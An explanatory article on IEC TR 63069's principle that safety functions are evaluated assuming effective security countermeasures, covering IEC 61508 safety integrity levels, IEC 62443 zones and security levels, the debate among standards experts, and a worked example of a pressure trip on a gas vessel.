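# The security-environment principle of IEC TR 63069 for industrial safety functions

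## What are industrial safety functions and security countermeasures?

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations rely on automatic systems to stop dangerous events. A safety function is an action, such as closing a valve when pressure is too high, that brings the plant to a safe state or keeps it there. A security countermeasure is a technical or organisational measure, such as a firewall or a rule about who may hold a password, that reduces a threat, a vulnerability or the harm from an attack. Safety functions and security countermeasures are usually handled by different engineers who work from different standards.

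IEC TR 63069 is a technical report on how safety and security engineers should work together, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the worldwide standards body for electrical technology. Its central principle is that safety engineers evaluate safety functions assuming that they sit inside a "security environment", an area where effective countermeasures are already in place. Security engineers, in turn, avoid degrading those functions. The principle joins the older practices of functional safety, which follows the IEC 61508 standard, and industrial cybersecurity, which follows the IEC 62443 series.

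### Functional safety

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, which causes harm only if some event exposes people or equipment to it. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses a washing machine as an example. The spinning drum and the water are the hazards, and the hazardous event is the door opening while the machine runs. Risk combines how often such an event happens with how bad the outcome is. The IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Depending on the sector, a public authority, the company or society at large may decide what risk is acceptable.

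Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. A thick vessel wall or a dike around a tank also makes a plant safer, but neither is part of functional safety because neither has to detect anything or act.

Functional safety is only one way to deal with hazards. An introductory guide, *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), gives priority to other means, such as removing a hazard through better design. Where designers cannot remove the hazard, they specify what a safety function must do and how likely it must be to succeed.

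In a process plant, the safety instrumented system (SIS) carries out safety functions. Its sensors measure the process, its logic solver compares the readings with a limit, and its actuators, usually valves, act on the result. The SIS supplements the control system that runs the plant from day to day, and it acts when that system has failed to keep the process within bounds.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for such systems. IEC first published it in 1998 and issued the current second edition in April 2010 (IEC, 2010). It has seven parts, four of them mandatory, and covers sixteen phases of a system's life, from concept to decommissioning. Manufacturers use it to develop devices and have them certified. Plant owners and engineering companies in the process industries mostly use IEC 61511, a sector standard derived from it.

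Both standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, according to how reliably the function must work. Each function has its own SIL, so one SIS can carry out functions with different SILs. In low-demand operation, the plant calls on a function less than once a year on average. For such functions, each SIL corresponds to a range of PFDavg, the average probability that the function fails when called on. The 61508 Association's slides, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), list these ranges with the corresponding risk reduction factors (1/PFDavg).

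| SIL | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 |

Functions that the plant needs more often, or continuously, have a separate scale based on dangerous failures per hour. IEC accepts no target below 0.00001 for a single system at the top of the low-demand scale. The draft third edition of the standard's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), explains this limit as about what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out even SIL 4 as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

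PFDavg is an average because a safety function can fail silently. A seized valve looks the same as one waiting to operate, so staff discover the fault only when they test the valve or when they need it to operate. Suppose a function has a 1% chance each year of developing a hidden dangerous fault, and staff test it once a year. A fault that arises at a random time lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it. The function is therefore out of action about 0.5% of the time, so its PFDavg is about 0.005. Testing twice a year would roughly halve this figure.

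### A vessel with a high-pressure trip

A hypothetical vessel holds a flammable gas, and the ordinary control system regulates its pressure through an outlet valve. If that valve closes when it should not, gas keeps flowing in and the pressure rises towards the vessel's bursting point. The SIS has one safety function, a high-pressure trip. A transmitter measures the pressure, the logic solver compares it with a limit, and an inlet valve closes to stop the flow if the pressure is too high.

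Dangerous pressure rises occur once in ten years (0.1 a year), and the owner tolerates one accident in a thousand years (0.001 a year). In a real project, engineers would identify the pressure rise in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which specialists examine the plant section by section, asking what would happen if the flow reversed, or if the flow, pressure or temperature were too high or too low. They would then estimate its frequency from company experience or handbooks of failure rates. Real tolerances can be far stricter than the one assumed here. Lundteigen gives once in 10,000 years as a common offshore oil and gas limit for losing a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes.

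If every pressure rise that the trip fails to stop leads to an accident, the trip must cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.001, a factor of 100. That calls for a PFDavg of 0.01 or better, which lies exactly on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Lundteigen meets the same borderline figure in a worked example and takes the stricter grade. The invented trip has a PFDavg of 0.005, inside the SIL 2 range, and the accident rate follows by multiplication:

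accident rate = demand rate × PFDavg = 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year

That is one accident in 2,000 years, half the tolerable rate. The calculation does not count any protection from a relief valve, the spring-loaded device that vents a vessel mechanically. A relief valve that failed one time in ten would reduce the rate to 0.00005 a year, provided that its failures were independent of the trip's. Without it, the calculation relies entirely on the trip, which is the part with electronics and software.

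### What PFDavg leaves out

A PFDavg calculation mainly covers random hardware faults, which come from wear and ageing and occur at a rate engineers can estimate. Systematic faults are mistakes in a specification, design, program or maintenance procedure, and they cause a failure whenever the triggering conditions arise. If a programmer sets the pressure limit too high, the trip will miss every pressure rise that stays below that limit, even if its components are new.

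IEC acknowledges in the 2025 draft that nobody can, in general, assign a probability to systematic failures. The standard addresses them with rules for writing specifications, dividing software into modules, reviewing designs and testing the result. The rules become stricter as the SIL rises. A team that meets all of them may claim that the function has achieved its target. The figure of 0.005 therefore rests partly on failure data and partly on a convention about good practice.

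For the same reason, a low PFDavg is not enough for a function to qualify for a SIL. The standard also limits how far a function may depend on a single device. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a SIL 2 pressure trip may use a single logic solver and a single valve but needs a second pressure transmitter, because the proposed transmitter type is complex and too few of its possible faults are either harmless or self-revealing.

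This calculation does not account for someone deliberately making the trip fail. The multiplication also assumes that pressure rises and trip failures are independent, which is reasonable for a worn valve and a drifting transmitter but much less so for an intruder who can reach both the control system and the SIS.

### Countermeasures, zones and security levels

IEC 62443 is about protecting against that intruder. The series covers the security of industrial automation and control systems, meaning the controllers, computers, networks and software that run a plant, and the procedures for operating and maintaining them. A committee at IEC and one at the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body, write it jointly. Both organisations sell the documents, and ISA's *Quick Start Guide* describes the technical content as identical. Part 1-1, which IEC (2009) published as a technical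 specification, provides the basic vocabulary.

Different parts of the ISA/IEC 62443 series are written for different readers. *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (2020), a guide from ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), distinguishes four roles. The asset owner operates the plant and remains accountable for its security, even after delegating the work. Product suppliers make the controllers and software, integration service providers assemble them into a working system, and maintenance service providers maintain that system. One company may fill several roles.

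Countermeasures may be technical, organisational or physical, such as access control built into a controller or a locked cabinet. Much industrial equipment stays in service long after its supplier has stopped supporting it, and old devices often lack built-in security features. In the second edition of Part 2-1, IEC (2024) lets owners of such equipment rely on compensating measures instead. Such measures could be a firewall in front of a controller with a vulnerable communication protocol, or a rule that staff must scan every memory stick before plugging it in.

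Security engineers organise these measures by dividing the plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with common security requirements. A conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. In the vessel example, the transmitter, logic solver and inlet valve of the trip could form one zone, the ordinary control system a second and the office network a third. The link that carries the trip's status to the operators' screens would be a conduit. The division limits how far an intruder can get after breaking in at one point. Part 3-2 contains the procedure for drawing the boundaries and requires owners to separate safety-related assets from the rest.

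Each zone and conduit then receives a security level (SL) from 1 to 4. The levels describe the attacker that the measures should resist, and IEC specifies the countermeasures required for each level.

| SL | Violation to resist | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
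| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

SL 1 covers mishaps such as a technician connecting a laptop to the wrong network. The biggest step is from SL 2 to SL 3, because SL 3 assumes an attacker who understands industrial equipment. ISAGCA distinguishes three uses of these four levels. The target level is the one the owner's risk assessment calls for, the capability level is the one a product can provide when properly configured, and the achieved level is the one the plant has in operation. A logic solver capable of SL 3 may sit in a zone that achieves only SL 1, for instance because nobody changed the default password.

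SIL and SL are easy to confuse because both run from 1 to 4. SIL 2 stands for a range of failure probabilities, whereas SL 2 stands for a kind of attacker and does not indicate how often that attacker will try or succeed. There is no conversion between the two scales, so an engineer cannot enter the security level of the trip's zone into the vessel calculation to get a corrected accident rate.

### Different opponents, different habits

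Safety engineers deal mostly with unintentional faults. Valves stick at roughly the same rate from year to year, so past records are a fair guide to the future. The main remaining danger is a design mistake, which the team tries to find through reviews and tests before the plant starts up. After this final validation, changes are expensive. The team has to return to whichever earlier phase of the life cycle a modification affects, and Lundteigen warns that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the field data behind a failure rate. Engineers therefore tend to leave a validated design alone unless they have a strong reason to change it.

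Attackers adapt, so if a firewall blocks one route, they look for another. A flaw that nobody knew about when the plant opened may also become public five years later, which can make the trip's zone easier to attack even though nothing in the plant has changed. Past records help less here, since a plant with no recorded intrusions may not have attracted an attacker yet.

For that reason, the IEC 62443 series gives every party continuing duties to respond to change. Suppliers must deliver security patches promptly, maintenance providers must watch for new threats and vulnerabilities, and owners must periodically reassess their measures. The newest addition, Part 2-2, continues this approach. ISA (2025) presents it as guidance for developing and validating a plant's protection and also for operating and maintaining it.

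The difference is one of degree, since safety teams also keep working after start-up. They record failures, use them to recalculate PFDavg, and undergo regular independent assessments, perhaps every five years. Suppliers of security patches must also check that an update does not break something else. But a safety team that collects good failure data hopes to confirm the existing design, while a security team expects to revise its measures even when they have worked.

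### How the two disciplines met

For a long time, there was little need to consider industrial safety functions and security countermeasures together. Before the 1980s, the logic of a safety system consisted of electromechanical relays, switches that engineers wired together by hand. To defeat such a system, an attacker generally had to reach the cabinet and alter the wiring.

When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many safety specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Lundteigen lists their objections: relay logic was easier to understand and verify, software faults could stay hidden for years, methods for developing critical software were immature, and a program was easier to modify than wiring, so an update might introduce a new fault. The specialists were worried about accidents, but an intruder can also deliberately change a program that is easy to modify.

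Industry adopted programmable safety systems because they can diagnose their own faults, report how quickly a valve closed, handle far more complex logic and support remote operation. Several of these benefits depend on a data connection between the safety system and something outside it. IEC 61508 gave the industry an agreed way to build programmable safety systems, and IEC notes in the 2025 draft that computers increasingly perform safety functions.

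The vessel's logic solver falls under both standards. The safety team treats it as part of a SIL 2 function with a PFDavg of 0.005, while the security team treats it as an asset in a zone with a target security level. The security team also treats the trip as an essential function, the IEC 62443 term for a function needed to maintain health, safety, the environment or the availability of the equipment. IEC has kept the two sets of requirements largely separate. In the third edition of IEC 61508-1, on which IEC (2026) closed voting on 13 November, one note refers readers to IEC 62443 for security requirements and another to IEC TR 63069 for coordination between the two fields.

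## What does IEC TR 63069 say?

IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, subtitled *Framework for functional safety and security*, gives guidance on applying the IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 series to the same plant. IEC published the first edition on 20 May 2019. Much of its thirty pages is vocabulary, because the two series sometimes define the same word differently. The guiding principles take up less than a page.

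Technical committee 65, which covers industrial measurement and control, is responsible for the document. As plants connected more of their equipment, often wirelessly, the committee's members became concerned that security incidents could disable safety functions. They asked whether companies should manage safety and security in cooperation, as one integrated system, or separately. A working group, WG 20, drafted the document in response. DIN's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2021), the German edition, describes the group's task as developing a framework "to bridge the requirements for safety and security". The document is intended for asset owners, system integrators, product suppliers, service providers and the authorities that assess plants. Other industries that use both series can also apply the guidance.

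IEC publishes a technical report when a committee has collected material that differs from a normal standard, such as a description of the state of the art. A technical report makes recommendations but sets no requirements, so a plant owner who disregards IEC TR 63069 breaks no IEC rule. The requirements are in IEC 61508 and IEC 62443. The committee may once have planned a technical specification, which can contain requirements. A brief by the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, listed the document as one due in June 2018 (IET, 2017).

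In July 2026, IEC's catalogue still listed the 2019 edition and no successor. The committee had undertaken to leave the text unchanged until the stability date, which the catalogue gave as 2026. After that, the committee can confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. A replacement, IEC TS 63069, is in draft. In PERA's training module *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, the control and safety engineer Ian Gibson describes it as a merger of the 2019 report with a companion document, IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), which IEC withdrew in January 2025. Gibson calls the draft purely informative and subject to revision. DIN, the German standards body, has since started a project on the same document, titled *Framework for safety and security*. According to the project's abstract, the document will contain requirements as well as recommendations.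 The successor may therefore have more authority than the 2019 text.

### The security environment

IEC TR 63069 defines a security environment as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Peter Ladkin, who worked on the revision of IEC 61508, discussed this definition on a mailing list for system-safety specialists shortly before the report was published. He writes that a longer explanation in the text describes the environment as the full set of countermeasures needed to protect the operation of the safety functions (Ladkin, 2019, *IEC TR 63069*).

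The collection includes measures at the environment's perimeter, measures governing how units inside it interact, and measures at the individual units. In the vessel example, a firewall facing the office network would be a perimeter measure. A rule about which messages the control system may send to the logic solver would govern interaction, and a password on the logic solver would protect a single unit.

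These measures may also protect things other than safety functions, as a guard at the plant gate does. IEC also distinguishes a security environment from a zone. The trip's security environment could include the guard, the rule about scanning memory sticks and a firewall elsewhere in the plant, because the trip depends on them even though they lie outside its zone.

Ladkin finds the wording confused, since a collection of measures, unlike an area, has no perimeter. Someone who pictures an area will ask whether the trip is inside it, but picturing a collection leads to the harder and more important question of whether any measure is missing. Martyn Thomas, another specialist on the list, took the explanation to describe a place with no vulnerabilities that could affect safety. Thomas (2019) wrote that everyone would like such a place, but that the definition does not help anyone build one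 or prove that they have one.

Ladkin prefers the definition used by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. That definition requires a description of the security environment to list the assets, security assumptions, threats and kinds of attacker, so a safety engineer can see what the protection covers. If the list for the vessel included outsiders on the office network but not a contractor with an infected laptop, the engineer would know that nobody had promised protection against the contractor. Under IEC's definition, the engineer has to look for that information in the security team's risk assessment.

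IEC's definition does not specify who decides whether the countermeasures are effective. The drafters' comments suggest that the security team does. One drafter told Ladkin that the environment consists of all the countermeasures defined in the threat-risk assessment, the analysis in which security specialists identify threats and choose measures against them. Bruce Hunter, a member of WG 20 writing in a personal capacity, likewise expected security experts to establish, maintain and assure the protective architecture (Hunter 2019, in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*). The asset owner remains accountable for the result under IEC 62443.

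A product supplier cannot easily make this declaration because it does not know the plant. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a specification for safety communication between machines, leaves security out of that specification and its compliance tests. It expects a threat and risk analysis of the final application instead.

In practice, the declaration can end up being no one's responsibility. Oliveira (2024), in *Safe and Secure by design*, a presentation from the testing company DEKRA, describes an integrator who builds a control system in the traditional way and then adds the cheapest available firewall, which comes with a certificate of compliance with IEC 62443. Oliveira asks whether anyone has switched on the necessary features, who verifies that the installed system achieves the security level, and who updates the protection as threats change. Without answers, the drawings may show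 protection that the firewall does not provide. Ladkin raises the same problem about the threat-risk assessment itself, and found nothing in the text to suggest that anyone should check it for completeness.

Even a sound declaration goes out of date. In results presented by Oliveira, a British working group lists the common false assumption that a system secure enough yesterday will be secure enough tomorrow. Contracts encourage this belief because a fixed security requirement limits the supplier's risk.

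### What the guiding principles ask of each team

IEC TR 63069 is best known for its guiding principle on the protection of safety implementations. It states that security countermeasures should guard safety-related systems and their safety functions against threats, and continues, "Evaluations of safety functions should be based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures."

For the vessel, this principle lets the safety team calculate the trip's PFDavg of 0.005 from hardware failures and test intervals, without adding a figure for sabotage. The security team has to make the assumption true by preventing an intruder from raising the pressure limit, blocking the transmitter's signal or reprogramming the logic solver. To do so, it needs the safety team to explain which components the trip depends on and what happens if they fail.

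Hunter reads the principle on the protection of security implementations as a warning that a safety function, or the way engineers install and maintain it, may let an attacker bypass the security countermeasures. For example, an emergency password that always works is useful to an attacker as well as an operator. Safety engineers may also put off security patches to keep a validated system stable, leaving a published vulnerability open.

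If the safety team wants a shared password so that any operator can reset the vessel's trip at night, under this principle it should raise the idea with the security team before setting the password. The security team has to explain which measures it relies on, because safety engineers can hardly avoid undermining measures they don't know about.

The third principle concerns the compatibility of implementations. Hunter thinks its main purpose is to prevent countermeasures and their updates from accidentally disturbing safety functions. For example, malware detection software might misidentify legitimate activity as an attack and block it. The security team should therefore test changes before applying them to the trip. The safety team should state what the trip needs, such as how fast the inlet valve must close, and help judge the test.

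These two principles can conflict over when to install a patch. Waiting too long leaves the logic solver exposed to attack, but installing the patch too quickly could block the trip. The security team knows how dangerous the vulnerability is and the safety team knows how much testing the safety function needs, so they have to choose the delay together.

### The exchange between the two life cycles

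WG 20 kept the safety and security risk assessments separate and recommended exchanges between them. The 2019 text contains a diagram of how safety and security interact, a table of activities for each stage of the life cycle, and a diagram that places both assessments within a higher-level risk assessment. The draft successor, as Gibson presents it, breaks the work into steps and lists each step's inputs and outputs. The steps begin late in preliminary engineering, before the owner fixes costs and schedules. Control, functional safety and cybersecurity engineers take part, along with specialists in the process and its operation.

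The teams begin with a shared description of the system. For the vessel, they would list the ordinary control system, the operators' screens, the connection to the office network and the trip's three components. They would also record what the owner wants, such as a display of the trip's status in the control room, and agree who is responsible for which equipment.

The safety team then carries out its hazard and risk analysis, assigns the trip the function of stopping a dangerous pressure rise, and marks the trip's components on the system diagram. It gives the security team the diagram, along with the hazards and their worst consequences.

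That information changes the security team's first assessment. A network diagram shows the logic solver as one small computer among many, but a team that knows its failure can release flammable gas can rank it by that consequence. The safety team should also share its assumption that pressure rises and trip failures are independent, so that the security team looks for any route from the control system to the trip.

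Next, the security team divides the system into zones and conduits and returns the updated diagram. The safety team uses the diagram to write the initial safety requirements, including the data that must flow to and from the trip. At this step it can notice, for example, that a proposed firewall sits between the transmitter and the logic solver, so a firewall fault would stop the pressure reading from reaching the logic solver.

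If the initial security risk is higher than the owner tolerates, the security team carries out a detailed assessment. The team uses the safety functions, existing safeguards and initial safety requirements as inputs, and examines particular attacks against known vulnerabilities. For the vessel, a maintenance laptop might carry malicious software into the trip's zone. The assessment produces security requirements, such as a rule that staff may connect only a dedicated laptop and must lock the logic solver against programming whenever that laptop is not connected.

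The teams then consolidate the safety and security requirements. Gibson's slides define a conflict as a situation in which uncoordinated safety and security measures keep the system from reaching its required performance. For example, the security team might want software to check every command to the inlet valve, delaying it by three seconds, while the safety team needs the valve to close within two seconds. They might move the check to the link with the control system, where a delay does no harm. If no arrangement satisfies both sets of requirements, the teams go back to the project's original scope and policies, and the owner might have to give up a feature such as the remote status display.

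In Ladkin's reconstruction of the 2019 report, the security team first assesses the risks and defines the security environment, and the safety team then analyses hazards on the assumption that security is assured. In Gibson's version of the draft, the hazard analysis comes before the first security assessment. Analysing hazards first tells the security team what the trip prevents, which it must know to choose adequate protection. But it also means that safety engineers initially rely on protection that nobody has designed yet, so the final consolidation is essential.

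### Returning to the analysis

The exchange continues after start-up. IEC TR 63069 covers incident handling, which IEC defines as the steps from detecting and reporting an incident to learning from it.

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the vessel's logic solver three years after start-up. The security team must reassess the threat and tell the safety team that the assumption behind the PFDavg of 0.005 is in doubt. According to *'til the Next Zero-Day Comes* (Hunter, 2022), the supplier usually then develops a patch, and the plant prepares it along with a way to restore the old version. Engineers check in a test environment that the patch is reliable and compatible with the safety functions before installing it on the live system. The aim is to keep exposure brief. In the meantime, the owner could disconnect the status link to the operators' screens if the operators can manage without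 it.

Both teams also have to revisit their assessments when the design changes. If the owner later wants engineers to adjust the pressure limit from their offices, the safety team has to consider a mistaken setting and the security team a malicious one. The security team also has to protect the new connection, a conduit that did not exist when it declared the original environment effective.

### Ignoring security and working in silence

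The assumption of effective countermeasures covers the evaluation of safety functions, such as the PFDavg calculation. It does not allow safety engineers to ignore security. They still have to supply hazards and worst consequences, keep emergency access from becoming a back door, and check patches. A technical report also cannot cancel requirements set elsewhere, and Oliveira points out that IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the SIS.

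The two teams still need to talk to each other under IEC TR 63069, though it can be misread as saying otherwise. During the mailing-list debate, Squair (2019) asked how security engineers are to know which countermeasures might harm safety if safety engineers ignore security. They cannot know without asking, so the compatibility principle is unworkable if the teams never meet. Hunter wrote that security practitioners need to work with safety practitioners before the safety practitioners rely on the countermeasures, and later added that the two sides need to have a conversation.

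Still, carelessness does not fully explain these misreadings. Ladkin (2019), replying to Hunter in the same discussion, says some members of WG 20 meant the separation literally and believed safety and security evaluations should have nothing to do with each other. Hunter would not speak for other members but conceded that the sentence about assuming effective countermeasures could have been phrased better.

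Companies often work in the way the misreading suggests. Peter Bishop of Adelard, a British safety consultancy, had mostly seen them carry out the two assessments separately, so separately that the safety assessor could not see the security recommendations (Bishop (2019), in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*). A guide from BSI, the British standards body, also notes a shortage of practical, day-to-day guidance on how safety and security experts can work together. A short list of principles does little to change this unless companies decide who sends what to whom.

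### Why the drafters separated the analyses

In *"Protected" Environments*, Ricque (2018), an engineer at the French company Safran, describes two camps that formed while WG 20 was drafting the text. One camp thought engineers should include attacks in the hazard and risk analysis like any other cause of dangerous failure, which might lead to a higher SIL or different system requirements. The other considered this far too expensive and complex for industry. It wanted a security environment around the safety functions so that the safety requirements would change little or not at all.

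The vessel example illustrates the second camp's concern. Suppose the safety team counted attacks on the control system as a cause of pressure rises, and so raised its estimate of dangerous rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. With a PFDavg of 0.005, the accident rate would become 0.0015 a year, above the tolerable 0.001. The team would have to redesign and revalidate the trip, and a new threat report the following year might change the estimate again. More reliable hardware would also do little against an intruder who can reprogram the logic solver, so the team might spend money on the wrong kind of protection.

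Ricque found that support for separation came mainly from machinery and manufacturing companies, and to some extent from the process industries. These industries can often run safety functions on dedicated hardware and software, which makes a protected enclosure plausible. Such separation is harder in cars and aircraft, and the opponents Ricque describes thought it absurd to consider those systems free from attacks.

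Hunter's reasons have more to do with numbers than with cost. Nobody can predict how often attackers will succeed when some vulnerabilities are still unknown and the attackers' expertise is uncertain. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of failures. By its usual logic, engineers who cannot establish a component's failure probability should set it to 1 and rely on something else. For the vessel, that rule would give the trip no credit. The accident rate would be 0.1 a year, or 0.01 with a relief valve that fails one time in ten, which is still ten times the tolerable rate. Almost any other safety function connected to a network would also get no credit. Assuming that countermeasures are effective avoids this, but it leaves the risk of a successful attack out of the calculation.

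David Mentré, another contributor to the discussion, argued that some such assumption is unavoidable. An attacker who can overwrite the software of a railway interlocking, the system that prevents conflicting train movements, can make it produce any output, including one that causes a collision. Safety engineering inside the device cannot help once its software has been replaced. Ladkin rejected the example because railway equipment is spread across the country and cannot be fenced off like a chemical reactor. His objection weakens the case for a security environment on the railways, but Mentré's point about overwritten software applies equally to the vessel's logic solver.

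Ladkin also denied that integration is impractical. Ladkin considered fault trees without numbers to be essentially the same technique as attack trees, which break an attack down into the steps it needs. Engineers could therefore ask how a device might malfunction without first sorting the causes into accidents and attacks. This answers the claim that nobody can analyse the two together, but it does not supply the missing probability, and Ladkin acknowledged that the two fields use different notions of risk.

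### Criticism of the published text

Ladkin agreed that countermeasures should be effective but objected to assuming that they are. *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019), a message sent a week after publication, called the report technically very poor. Ladkin's symposium paper *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (2020) described the security environment as too strong a notion and the accompanying risk analysis as incomplete. *A Comment on IEC TR 63069* (Thomas, 2020), from the same symposium, called the text a misleading guide to the cybersecurity that safety-critical systems need.

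The message that Ricque was answering illustrates the objection with an example. Cables and signal repeaters connect a control computer in one building to a turbine in another. Engineers who assume that the environment is secure will use an error-detecting code to protect the messages against random corruption, but see no need for encryption. An employee with access to a repeater could then intercept and alter the messages. Ladkin asked whether any civilian safety system had an environment secure enough to justify the assumption, since standards should reflect the state of the art.

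A competent threat-risk assessment would find the repeater and call for encryption or a locked cabinet. But if the assessment comes late or stays with the security team, the engineers choosing the protocol may never hear about its findings. The example is therefore strongest as an objection to the literal separation that some WG 20 members wanted. It also shows how much Hunter's version depends on the teams conferring before they rely on the countermeasures.

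Ladkin also asked where anyone is told to compare safety requirements with security requirements and resolve contradictions. The question was for colleagues revising IEC 61508 who thought that the two analyses could be completely separate. As an analogy, engineers concerned only with keeping an airport terminal's vending machines available would open the terminal around the clock, while those concerned with security would open it only when guards are on duty. IEC TR 63069 includes a clause on trade-off analysis, but it is less than a page long. The consolidation step in the draft successor is a fuller answer.

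Other complaints are about the drafting. A table of terms with multiple definitions lists twelve terms, but Ladkin found that six of them have only one definition. Ladkin counted about sixty terms with multiple definitions across IEC 61508 and IEC 62443, and the definitions of about half differ moderately or significantly. Ladkin and others had commented on the drafts, but as far as Ladkin knew, none of their formal comments reached WG 20. National committees choose which comments to forward, and the working group only has to address those.

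The dispute continued in the revision of IEC 61508. Ladkin proposed making two recommendations about security vulnerabilities mandatory during hazard and risk analysis, and adding a duty to fulfil the resulting security requirements. A rival proposal would have excluded security analysis from the standard. Part 1 of the third edition leaves the detailed security work to other documents, so the quality of the guidance on coordination matters more.

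## How is a security environment built and kept effective?

IEC TR 63069 defines the security environment but gives no method for building one. Part 3-2 of the IEC 62443 series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), provides a method. It states that there is "no simple recipe", because plants face different threats and owners tolerate different amounts of risk. It therefore sets the order of the work and the records to keep, and leaves most of the judgement to the owner.

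### The procedure applied to the vessel

The security team first defines the system under consideration, which is the equipment it will assess. It draws a perimeter around that equipment and lists every access point. For the vessel, the list would include the control system, the operators' screens, the trip's three components, the status link, the office connection and the maintenance laptop. The team cannot rely on drawings alone, because they can omit access points. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from six other countries published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance for industrial networks, in 2026. One of its examples is an unsecured radio link that appears on no network diagram but still gives an intruder a way in.

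The team then makes an initial risk assessment, taking the worst outcome, a release of flammable gas, from the safety team's hazard analysis. ISAGCA describes the method as assuming a threat likelihood of one and looking only at the worst case. Hunter described the same pessimistic assumption in fault trees, where it would give the trip no credit for reducing risk. The assumption is less of a problem at this stage because the team only wants to find out which equipment matters most.

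The next step is the division into zones and conduits. Safety equipment and business equipment each need a zone separate from the rest. Part 3-2 also recommends separate zones for wireless devices, devices that staff connect temporarily and devices that connect from outside the plant. The vessel therefore gains a zone for the maintenance laptop and, if the supplier has remote access, another for the supplier's computer. An owner who cannot separate the trip from the control system must treat the whole shared zone as safety-related, and so must protect the control system as strictly as the trip.

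The team compares the initial risk with the limit the owner tolerates. The risk of a gas release with an assumed likelihood of one clearly exceeds that limit, so the team then assesses the trip's zone in detail.

That assessment has thirteen steps. Suppose the threat is malicious software on the maintenance laptop that raises the trip's pressure limit. The team looks for vulnerabilities that would let the software in, records the worst consequence and estimates the likelihood as if there were no countermeasures. The series prescribes no method, as the industrial security company Dragos notes in *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*. Teams often use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence, and IEC supplies sample matrices in several sizes. On a five-by-five grid, the laptop threat might score 4 for likelihood and 5 for consequence.

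The team sets the target security level at this point, before counting the countermeasures already on site, so the target depends on the danger, not on the equipment the plant already has. A locked cabinet and a dedicated laptop might then bring the likelihood down to 2. If the owner accepts a likelihood of no more than 1 for a consequence this severe, the team has to add another countermeasure, such as a key switch on the logic solver that blocks programming during normal operation.

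IEC allows teams to judge likelihood qualitatively, from the attacker's motivation and capability, the history of similar threats, the known vulnerabilities and the attractiveness of the target. The safety team cannot use the result in its accident-rate calculation, because a likelihood score such as 2 is not a frequency.

The safety and security assessments can also become circular. The security team may lower its consequence rating because the vessel has a trip, while the safety team relies on security to keep the trip working. When assessing an attack on the trip, the security team should give credit to the mechanical relief valve, which cannot be reprogrammed, but not to the trip.

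The team records the outcome in a cybersecurity requirements specification, which describes the countermeasures, the zones, the physical and logical surroundings, the threats considered and the risk the owner tolerates. This document supplies much of what Ladkin found missing from IEC TR 63069's definition of a security environment. A safety engineer could check whether the threats considered include a contractor with an infected laptop.

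Finally, the owner's management approves the results, because the specialists who run such assessments usually have no authority to accept risk for the company. Whoever signs accepts the residual risk of attack, which the PFDavg of 0.005 does not include.

### Seven foundational requirements

IEC 62443 divides technical security into seven foundational requirements. A target level can be one number or a set of seven, one for each foundational requirement. Part 3-3, published in 2013, gives the detailed requirements under each. The targets in this table are invented for the vessel's trip.

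| Foundational requirement | What it means for the trip | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Every person, program and device proves its identity before gaining access | 3 |
| Use control | An operator can view the trip's status but cannot change the pressure limit | 3 |
| System integrity | Nobody can alter the program or the pressure reading unnoticed | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the trip's data | 1 |
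| Restricted data flow | Only necessary messages cross the zone boundary | 3 |
| Timely response to events | Staff learn of a violation quickly and keep the evidence | 2 |
| Resource availability | The trip keeps working when someone floods the network with traffic | 3 |

Confidentiality has the lowest target because an outsider cannot cause a gas release by reading the vessel's pressure. In an office, the order might well be reversed. A single SL 3 target for the whole zone would hide this difference, and the owner might pay for encryption that the trip hardly needs while neglecting the key switch.

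The target level is only a requirement, and both the product's capability level and the plant's achieved level may fall short of it. For example, if the logic solver accepts only one shared password, its capability level for identification might be 1 against a target of 3. The owner could replace the logic solver, or could keep it and add a workstation that checks each engineer individually before giving access, with the cabinet locked so that nobody can bypass the workstation.

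Suppose instead that the logic solver has a capability of 3 but an engineer leaves the key switch in the programming position for convenience. The target, the capability and the product certificate are unchanged, but the achieved level has dropped. The safety team's assumption depends on the achieved level, which is the hardest of the three levels to establish because it depends on people's recent actions.

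### Separate, interfaced or integrated

Neither IEC 62443 nor IEC 61511 specifies how closely the trip may connect to the control system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide for plant owners, sorts the options by how much the two systems share.

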